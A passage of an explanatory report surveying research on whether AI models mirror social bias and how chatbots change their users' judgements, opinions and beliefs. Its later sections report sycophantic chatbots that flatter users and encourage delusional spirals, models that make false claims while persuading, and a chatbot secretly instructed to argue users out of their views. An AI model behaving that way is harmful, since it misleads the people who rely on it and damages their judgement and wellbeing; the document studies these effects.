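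But people who write captions tend to mention gender when it is unexpected. Captions mentioned gender for 68% of female mechanics and only 30% of male ones. At those rates, if 200 of 1,000 photographed mechanics were women, 64 women and 560 men would have captions that didn't mention gender. Women would be 20% of all the mechanics but only 10% of those described simply as "mechanic", the word a neutral prompt uses. When Seshadri and colleagues compared the generated pictures only with photographs whose captions were neutral and worded like the prompts, the exaggeration fell to 4.4 points.

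The model had therefore learned its captions fairly accurately. This doesn't make its pictures more representative, because someone who asks for an engineer still gets a man nine times out of ten. Whether the model amplifies bias depends on which photographs one compares its pictures with.

### Language models as survey respondents

A language model that has learned how different people talk might be able to answer surveys on their behalf. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) credits Lisa Argyle and colleagues with introducing "silicon samples" in 2023, in which a model answers as members of various demographic groups, as a cheap substitute for interviewing them. That same year, Shibani Santurkar and colleagues compared models' answers with Pew Research Center polls and found that the models systematically over-represented some groups and under-represented others.

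Santurkar and colleagues also found that base models, which have had only the first stage of training, matched the polls more closely than models with later training, according to *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026). Some later researchers chose base models because training on human ratings had skewed the opinions that models expressed. Others reported that models with later training gave much the same answers whichever person they were supposed to be, so variety within each group disappeared.

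Grief-Albert and colleagues suspected that researchers were mixing up two tasks. In one, a model plays one respondent after another and the researcher counts the answers. In the other, the researcher asks the model what percentage of people would choose each option. They tested both tasks on three pairs of small open models, each a base model and its further-trained version, using 59 questions about economics from a 2019 Pew survey. The table shows the average share of answers that would have to move to a different option to match the real survey.

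| | Playing respondents | Estimating percentages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-14B, base | 26% | 24% |
| Qwen3-14B, further trained | 46% | 21% |
| Olmo 3 32B, base | 27% | 22% |
| Olmo 3 32B, further trained | 43% | 19% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | not tested | 14% |
| Equal shares for every option | 27% | 27% |

Later training made the larger models better at estimating opinion but much worse at answering as if they were respondents. In that role, the further-trained models also made groups such as Democrats and Republicans about twice as different as they really are, while base models made them about 30% too similar. A researcher who fills a simulated society with further-trained models may therefore get caricatures, which fits what Chang and colleagues found when language models chose friends for invented Americans. But even the base models did no better by this measure than giving every option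 an equal share, although they did better on a measure that treats a near miss as a smaller error.

The strongest current models are considerably better at estimating. Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, tested sixteen models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, and expressed their accuracy as the number of randomly chosen people a pollster would have to interview to do equally well. If V is how much a single person's answer varies and G is the model's average squared error, that number is

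r = V / G

If a question splits people 60 to 40, V is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48. A model that is wrong by 10 percentage points on each option has a G of 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. Its squared error therefore equals the expected squared error of a random sample of 0.48 / 0.02 = 24 people.

On 961 older questions from around the world, small open models were worth 6 to 8 people and the best model was worth 23. On 250 questions that pollsters asked in October and November 2026, after the developers had trained all the models, the best model was worth 49. Most of these new polls came from the United States and Western Europe, where every model does better, so the higher figure doesn't mean that the models predict new polls better than old ones. On surveys from Africa and Latin America, even the best model was worth only 13 to 17 people.

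These are small numbers, since a national poll usually interviews about a thousand people. They are also averages, which hide large errors on some questions. The best model was more accurate than a poll of 23 people on three-quarters of the older questions, but the worst tenth of the questions accounted for half of its squared error, and nobody can tell in advance which questions those will be. On 21 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, Claude Fable 5.2 was as accurate as a poll of 345 people. But the survey's results are widely available online, so accurate answers may only show that the results were in the model's training data.

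Asking several models doesn't help much, because they make the same mistakes. All sixteen together gave only as much information as 25 people. When the best model was wrong by more than five points, the second-best was wrong in the same direction 93% of the time. So if two models agree that most people hold some opinion, their agreement is very weak confirmation.

### Pictures of people at work

Image models are easier to compare with reality in one respect, because governments publish how many men and women work in each occupation. In *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models*, Contreras (2025) asked 13 commercial models for pictures of people in 75 jobs, without mentioning gender.

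| Type of job | Men in the American workforce | Men in the pictures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stereotypically male | 81% | 93% |
| Neither | 50% | 68% |
| Stereotypically female | 17% | 23% |

Contreras concludes that the models amplify stereotypes, but that holds only for the stereotypically male jobs. In the stereotypically female jobs, the pictures showed a larger share of men than the workforce has, so the models weakened the stereotype. A general tendency to draw men explains all three rows better. Small differences don't mean much, because Contreras used language models to look up the employment figures and software from Aymara, Contreras's employer, to generate the prompts and score the pictures.

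The share of men also varied between models, from 47% to 73%. The model that Contreras rated fairest showed nearly equal numbers of men and women, and smaller gender differences between jobs than really exist. People may reasonably prefer such a model, but it depicts the workforce less accurately.

Newer image models haven't steadily become more accurate. For *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) made 8,000 pictures of 20 occupations with four successive versions of Stable Diffusion. On average, women's share of the pictures was 27 percentage points below their share of the workforce in the first version, 28 in the second, 31 in the third and 20 in the fourth. Women are 48% of American scientists but were between 1% and 18% of those pictured. The latest of these versions is already well behind the best commercial models. In a small trial with five occupations, OpenAI's GPT-image-1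 produced a lower share of men than the Stable Diffusion models did, but the share was still 69%.

Among more recent models, the direction of the error depends on the company. In January 2026, Balestrio asked two of them 400 times each for a photorealistic picture of "a person" (*Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, 2026). OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 drew men 64% of the time and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image 1% of the time. Changing the wording could also reverse the result within one model. GPT Image 1.5 drew men 99% of the time for "a human being" and 28% for "someone". Software classified 96% of the people in all the pictures as white, a much higher share than in the world's population.

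Two models that give opposite answers can't both accurately reflect the same society. The companies that made them presumably both used enormous numbers of pictures from the web, so the difference probably comes from what each company selected or rewarded. Neither publishes enough about its training for outsiders to check.

### The same model asked and writing

Whether a language model matches the population can depend on the task. For *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (2026), Kazemi, Popli and colleagues surveyed 695 people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria about who usually does each of 22 jobs and household tasks. They then asked eight language models, including GPT-5.1, the same questions. The five general-purpose models' answers followed each country's survey closely, with an average correlation of 0.81.

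When the researchers asked the models to write films, podcasts and other media about someone doing the same work, the male share across the 22 roles rose from about 44% in the direct answers to 66%. For cooking, it rose from 16% to 79%. The sizes of these increases are rough because the direct-answer figures come from converting a five-point scale into percentages, but the direction is clear. In real film and television, about 75% of characters are men.

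A model can apparently contain fairly accurate information about who cooks and still write scripts the way screenwriters do. That would make sense if it learned about cooking from many kinds of text but learned to write scripts from scripts. Kazemi and colleagues didn't examine the training data to confirm this, but one of their results gives it some support. The only model that shifted towards women was UlizaLlama3, which its developers had trained further on conversations mostly with pregnant women and new mothers.

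The shift was also four to six times as large in Hindi and Yoruba as when the researchers asked in English about Indians and Nigerians, though there was none in Hausa. Telling the models to include a balance of genders didn't restore accuracy, because most of them then wrote too many women. GPT-5.1's scripts had correlated moderately with the surveys (0.45), but with that instruction the correlation became slightly negative.

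### What goes missing

A model could get every average right and still leave out the unusual answers. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) argues that generative models usually fail to capture the full variety of their data, so minorities can disappear from the output even if the data represent the world perfectly. In a test that asks for words as unrelated as possible, *CreativityNeuro* (2026) found that six open models each drew a quarter of their output from just ten words. "Galaxy", "quasar" and "xylophone" were among those words in all three families of models. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) tested 23 models in 13 languages and found that answers were generally too similar, both within each model and between models, so the problem is not limited to English.

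The cause of AI models' lack of variety isn't settled. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (2026) cites research in which even leading models were much less varied than people, especially after extensive later training. But *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) mentions evidence that models trained on human preferences can give more varied answers than base models if only good answers are counted. This excludes nonsense, which can make a base model's output more varied without making it more useful.

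One large study found that AI models' answers can regain variety while one kind of answer stays missing. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) took research questions from 121,640 papers in biology, medicine, chemistry and the social sciences. They gave 26 language models each question and its background, but not the paper's hypotheses, and asked for predictions. By the researchers' measure, models that reason at length before answering produced hypotheses as varied as the scientists', while the other models' hypotheses were much more similar to one another.

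Scientists sometimes predict that there will be no effect, for example that a drug won't change survival. The authors had done this in 0.8% of the papers, and every model did it much less often. In 90.6% of the cases where the authors had predicted no effect, none of the models did. The difference in overall rates is better evidence than the 90.6% figure, because if 26 models each predicted no effect in 0.8% of papers, chosen at random, all of them would still miss a given case 81% of the time. That difference persisted when models could search the web.

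Bao and colleagues suggest that the models learned this from the scientific literature, which contains too few studies that found nothing because researchers often leave them unpublished. Later training that makes models agreeable might also contribute, but base models, which lack that training, didn't consistently predict more absences. The comparison with scientists isn't entirely fair, because they may have seen preliminary results that the models hadn't. Still, if the models did learn this from the literature, they strengthened a bias in what scientists publish, much as Zhao and colleagues' program did with the cooks.

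### Which outputs are evidence about society

An embedding trained on text from a known period is good evidence about that text. Garg and colleagues found that the adjectives closest to words for women in 1910 included "charming", "placid" and "delicate", and that the associations changed most during the women's movement of the 1960s and 1970s. For the 1970s and 1990s, they compared the embeddings with ratings of the same adjectives by people at the time, and the two agreed reasonably well. The method is useful because nobody can survey the people of 1910, but it describes only those whose writing reached print.

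A current model's direct estimate of public opinion is weak evidence where pollsters have asked many similar questions, and weaker still elsewhere. It is much more useful when combined with a real survey. Suppose a model overstates support for a tax by 10 points among all voters and by 9 points among women. Its estimate of the difference between the two groups is then only one point off. A pollster who knows the true overall figure can add the estimated difference to it and get a figure for women that is also only one point off. When Bang and colleagues gave Claude Fable 5.2 the real overall result, its estimates for groups such as women or young voters went from being worth a survey of 27 group members to being worth a survey of 163. But a model can't replace the survey that supplies the overall figure, and it is least reliable for people who are underrepresented in polls and on the web.

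The stories, pictures and single answers a model produces are poor evidence of how common anything is in society. If a chatbot repeats a prejudice, somebody very probably wrote something like it, but even a thousand repetitions don't show that many people believe it. People may also hold views that a model never expresses. These outputs are evidence about the product, which matters because many people see them.

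To find out where a bias came from, researchers need the training data and the base model, which is the model before later training. Seshadri and colleagues could trace the missing engineers to the captions because Stable Diffusion's training data were public. The companies behind the leading language models don't release their base models, so outside researchers can't repeat Grief-Albert and colleagues' comparison on the models that most people use.

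## What happens to people who use AI

Vallor thinks AI both reflects the society that made it and changes the people who use it. To test whether it changes them, researchers have to measure people before and after they use AI, or compare them with people who don't. They have done this for quick judgements, political opinions, conspiracy beliefs and personal quarrels, mostly in short experiments with paid volunteers.

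### How a small bias grew

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) followed a bias from one group of people to a model and then to another group. First, 50 people each saw 100 sets of 12 faces, for half a second per set, and judged whether the faces were more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half of the sets were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers trained a neural network on these 5,000 answers and tested it on 300 new sets, half of them sadder. The network answered "more sad" 65% of the time.

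The network exaggerated the bias because people's answers were inconsistent. When the researchers trained it on correct answers, after switching just enough of them to make 53% "more sad", its bias stayed at 3 points. When they trained it on random answers, 53% of them "more sad", it called every set "more sad" because that was the best guess.

Next, 50 new people judged sets of faces on their own and answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time, showing almost no bias. They then judged 300 more sets, each time giving their own answer, seeing the network's and having the chance to change theirs. The researchers were mainly interested in the first answer, which people gave before seeing the network's. Three other groups did the same task, but either saw other people's answers or were misled about whose answers they were seeing.

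| Whose answers they saw | Whose they thought they were | "More sad" at the start | "More sad" at the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Network | AI | 50.7% | 61.4% |
| Network | Another person | 50.5% | 55.3% |
| People | AI | 49.0% | 54.6% |
| People | Another person | 51.5% on average | No significant change |

People who worked with the AI therefore became more biased than people who worked with other people. This was partly because the AI's answers were more biased than the human answers, which were "more sad" only about 55% of the time. People also learned more from the same answers when they thought an AI had given them.

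The researchers call this a feedback loop, but they tested only one pass through it, because they didn't retrain the network on the new participants' answers. They also didn't test how long the bias lasted. In another task, people estimated how many dots were moving to the right. An algorithm that overestimated the number made people's estimates too high, while an accurate one reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. People thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, but the two had about the same influence.

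Glickman and Sharot also tested the image generator Stable Diffusion. When they asked it for pictures of financial managers, 85% showed white men. Participants chose which of six people, a man and a woman from each of three racial groups, was most likely to be a financial manager, both before and after seeing the generated pictures three at a time for a second and a half. The share of choices that went to the white man rose from 32% to 38%. The choices of a control group that saw abstract patterns didn't change significantly. An unrepresentative picture of society can therefore change people's judgements, at least for a few minutes.

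### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Chatbots can also change political opinions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. On average, people's agreement moved by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale, compared with people who had no such conversation.

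Giving AI models personal information about the people they were trying to persuade added less than one point to their effect, although many people fear this kind of persuasion. Telling the models to concentrate on facts and evidence worked better. It moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the models were told only to be as persuasive as possible. The models were generally most persuasive when they made the most factual claims.

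The models were also less accurate when told to use facts. Under that instruction, 62% of the claims from a March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. But telling a model to make things up didn't make it more persuasive. The false claims seem to be mostly a by-product of making so many claims.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled people, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, were paid to prepare and could earn large bonuses, but the AI still shifted people's views 4.6 points further. The advantage disappeared when the researchers limited the AI to messages as short and slow as a person's and compared it with debaters who had practised against it. The AI was apparently more persuasive because it could produce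 more material, not because it had any special power over people. The danger is that people were bad at noticing errors. Those who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had lied.

Most of the effect wore off. In the 2025 experiments, 36–42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. After five to ten months in the 2026 experiments, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

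### Conspiracy theories, for and against

A technology can also change people's beliefs for the better. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) recruited 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Each described the theory and their evidence for it, and rated their belief from 0 to 100. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against the theory for about eight minutes, responding to that evidence. A control group discussed something else with the same model.

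In two experiments, belief fell by 16.8 and 12.3 points more than in the control group. In the first, 27% of the people who discussed their theory with the AI came to think it was probably false, compared with 2% of the control group. The researchers contacted these participants again after ten days and two months and found no significant change. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the AI's claims as true and none as false.

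*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) tested why this worked by changing one feature of the conversation at a time. Telling people in advance that the AI would try to persuade them, presenting the conversation as a debate and halving the length of the AI's replies each made no detectable difference, though the experiment could have detected only large differences. But telling the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoning reduced the fall in belief from 10.9 points to 3.8. In a second experiment, a single message tailored to the person had about 79% of the effect of a whole conversation.

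This is a problem for Dan Williams's argument that people mostly look for material that supports what they already want to believe. Many of these believers had apparently never come across a good answer to their evidence, and some changed their minds when they did. Williams could reply that the researchers paid them to read it. People may avoid such answers in ordinary life but still find them convincing when shown them.

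The same method can also increase belief in conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) recruited 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory. A version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against the theory and raised it by 13.6 when it argued in favour. The ordinary version raised belief by about as much. When the researchers told it to use only accurate arguments, it raised belief by 4.6 points but lowered it about as much as before. A newer model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to argue for the theories. Whether belief rose or fell therefore depended on the model's instructions and what its developers allowed.

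### Writing with a biased assistant

A writing assistant can influence people without arguing with them, by suggesting words they may adopt as their own. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant set up to favour one side, which affected both what they wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

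The posts therefore misled readers about what the writers would have said without help, and the writers' own opinions then moved towards the views in the posts. Ordinary assistants can also favour a side even when nobody has set them up to do so. *IssueBench* (2025) tested models with about 2.5 million realistic writing requests, and on a subset of 20 issues, all the models' positions were much closer to those of Democratic voters than to those of Republican voters. These findings don't show how much this kind of bias changes users' opinions, because Jakesch and colleagues chose the side deliberately and measured opinions straight after the writing task.

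*How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) studies how AI writing help affects readers' impressions of writers and their opinions. Hundreds of millions of people use such tools, so readers could misjudge public opinion even if nobody's views had changed.

### Chatbots that agree too much

Sycophancy is excessive agreement or flattery by a chatbot. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models approved of users' actions 49% more often than people did. In an experiment described in the paper's 2025 version, 800 people discussed a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot. On a seven-point scale, those who used a sycophantic chatbot felt about one point more in the right than those who used a franker one. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise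 or otherwise make amends. Yet they trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again.

Discussing a decision with a chatbot can bring people who disagree closer together, even when the chatbot mostly supports the side each person already favors. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, studied 1,500 people and 30 kinds of decision, such as how to invest or how much to give away. Participants first said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with a chatbot, which gave 63% more arguments for their side than against it. Those who had started on opposite sides ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than people who didn't use a chatbot. Of 249 experts the researchers surveyed, 82% had expected the chatbot to move participants further apart.

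The two sets of results can both be right because the experiments make different comparisons. Suppose someone's certainty of being in the right after a quarrel would be 70 out of 100 with no chatbot, 65 after talking to a flattering one and 50 after talking to a frank one. Cheng and colleagues' experiment would find that the flattering chatbot raised certainty by 15 points compared with the frank one, while an experiment like Conlon and Schwardmann's would find that it lowered certainty by 5 points compared with no chatbot. But quarrels may not work like this, because the chatbot gets only one side of the story and may have few facts to add. In the decisions Conlon and Schwardmann studied, the chatbot could supply information, and people's views moved closer together when it stated more facts.

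A model that the researchers made even more sycophantic brought people together less, but still didn't leave them further apart than using no chatbot. Users also found it less useful and less enjoyable. They may like flattery only up to a point, which would reduce the commercial pressure to provide more. Other experiments are more worrying. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), people tried to discover a hidden rule. Conlon and Schwardmann say the results show that AI may strengthen people's tendency to favour evidence for what they already think.

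Longer trials are rare. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time* (2026) compared people assigned to talk to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot every other day for three weeks with people who had no chatbot. A single conversation might not reveal the effect in the title, because it is a change in how people see their relationships.

*How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) summarises a four-week trial by Fang and colleagues in which the assigned conditions had no significant effect, but people who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it. As with hostility and social media use, it isn't clear whether the heavier use came before the loneliness and dependence or after them.

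### Reports of delusions

Some people have come to hold bizarre beliefs during long conversations with chatbots, such as that the chatbot is conscious or has a divine message for them. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) reports that the Human Line Project, which collects such cases, had documented almost 300. Serious cases have been linked to at least 14 deaths.

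*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that chatbots encouraged users' grand ideas about themselves and used affectionate language. The conversations also included false claims that AI is conscious. Romantic or friendly messages were associated with extremely long conversations. *DelusionEval* (2026) tested newer models on transcripts from 18 people who reported delusional spirals and found that the models still behaved in ways associated with delusions.

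On one view, these people were already vulnerable and AI only gave their delusions a subject. ChatGPT has about a billion weekly users. If one in 100,000 of them developed a delusion each year for reasons unrelated to AI, that would be 10,000 people, and some of them would presumably talk to ChatGPT about their beliefs. A few hundred cases therefore can't show that chatbots cause delusions, although many more may have gone unreported.

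On the other view, the chatbot feeds or creates the belief. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling* uses a mathematical model to argue that this could happen even to a perfectly rational user, and that requiring a sycophantic chatbot to be truthful would reduce the problem but not eliminate it. True statements can mislead when the chatbot chooses which ones to mention. Suppose a user thinks there is a 10% chance of having made a great discovery. Three facts support the idea and seven count against it. Each supporting fact triples the odds, and each opposing fact divides them by three. A user who heard all ten would put the chance at about 0.1%. But if the chatbot mentions only the three supporting facts and the user takes them for a fair selection, the odds rise from 1:9 to 3:1, or a 75% chance. Conlon and Schwardmann think experienced users learn to allow for flattery, which would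 protect them, but a few may not.

Both views may be partly right, as in the town where attacks depended on both existing hostility and a platform. A chatbot might harm a vulnerable person who would otherwise have stayed well, yet be safe for someone less vulnerable. So even if most of the people in these cases had been ill before, the chatbot could still have contributed.

The best way to tell these views apart would be to count all new cases of psychosis, whatever the delusions are about. If AI only supplies the subject of delusions, the total should stay the same while more delusions involve chatbots. If AI creates delusions, the total should rise in groups that take up chatbots, compared with similar groups that don't. If AI only brings on illness sooner in people who would have developed it anyway, the total should rise and later fall. Health records could show this, but researchers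 would need to know who used a chatbot, how much they used it, and when they became ill.

AI companies could also make a chatbot less flattering for a random group of users and follow what happened to them. The experiment would have to be enormous. If one person in 100,000 developed a delusion with the less flattering version and two in 100,000 with the ordinary one, a million users in each group would produce only about 10 cases in the first group and 20 in the second.

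### From the laboratory to ordinary use

In most persuasion experiments, researchers pay people to discuss politics with a chatbot. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people use one for their own purposes. They built a chatbot with the usual features and gave participants four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, some of the 3,160 participants used a version secretly instructed to argue against the user's opinion of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. Others used an ordinary version, and some of those also had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

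The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved people by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. The researchers estimate that in a vote on a monthly payment of $1,500, the open conversation would have changed the result by about 21 percentage points and the hidden persuasion by about 1, though the smaller estimate is too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people who had the secret version never encountered the subject, even though the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. The effect was small not only because of how rarely the subject came up. Among people who did receive the arguments, the estimated effect was still only 0.068 standard deviations, probably because a passing mention is much weaker than a whole conversation. People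 with the secret version were also slightly more likely to think the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it.

This is good evidence that laboratory experiments exaggerate how much a company could influence people by secretly changing a chatbot's instructions. It's less informative about people who ask for political advice, since they start the conversation themselves. Such conversations seem to be uncommon. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that, in the last week of September 2026, about 0.5% of American conversations with its chatbot Claude touched on elections or voting, and almost 6% on politics or social issues more broadly. The experiment also covered only one issue, which most people had not thought much about. A company that trained its model to favour one side on every subject would have more chances to influence people, but it would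 also be more likely to get caught.

Eight weeks is long for an experiment in this field, but many people will use AI for decades, and some will start as children. None of these experiments can show whether small effects would fade between conversations, as the political effects largely did, or build up through daily use. They also measure only effects on individuals. If a billion people consult a few models with similar biases, the models' errors may not cancel out the way the errors of a billion different friends might.

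To measure a society-wide effect, researchers would have to compare whole communities, as they did with Russian cities that got VK earlier or later. Because chatbots became available almost everywhere at about the same time, researchers would need to find places where people adopted them at different speeds for reasons unrelated to their politics or health. A company could create a better comparison by changing its model in some cities before others.
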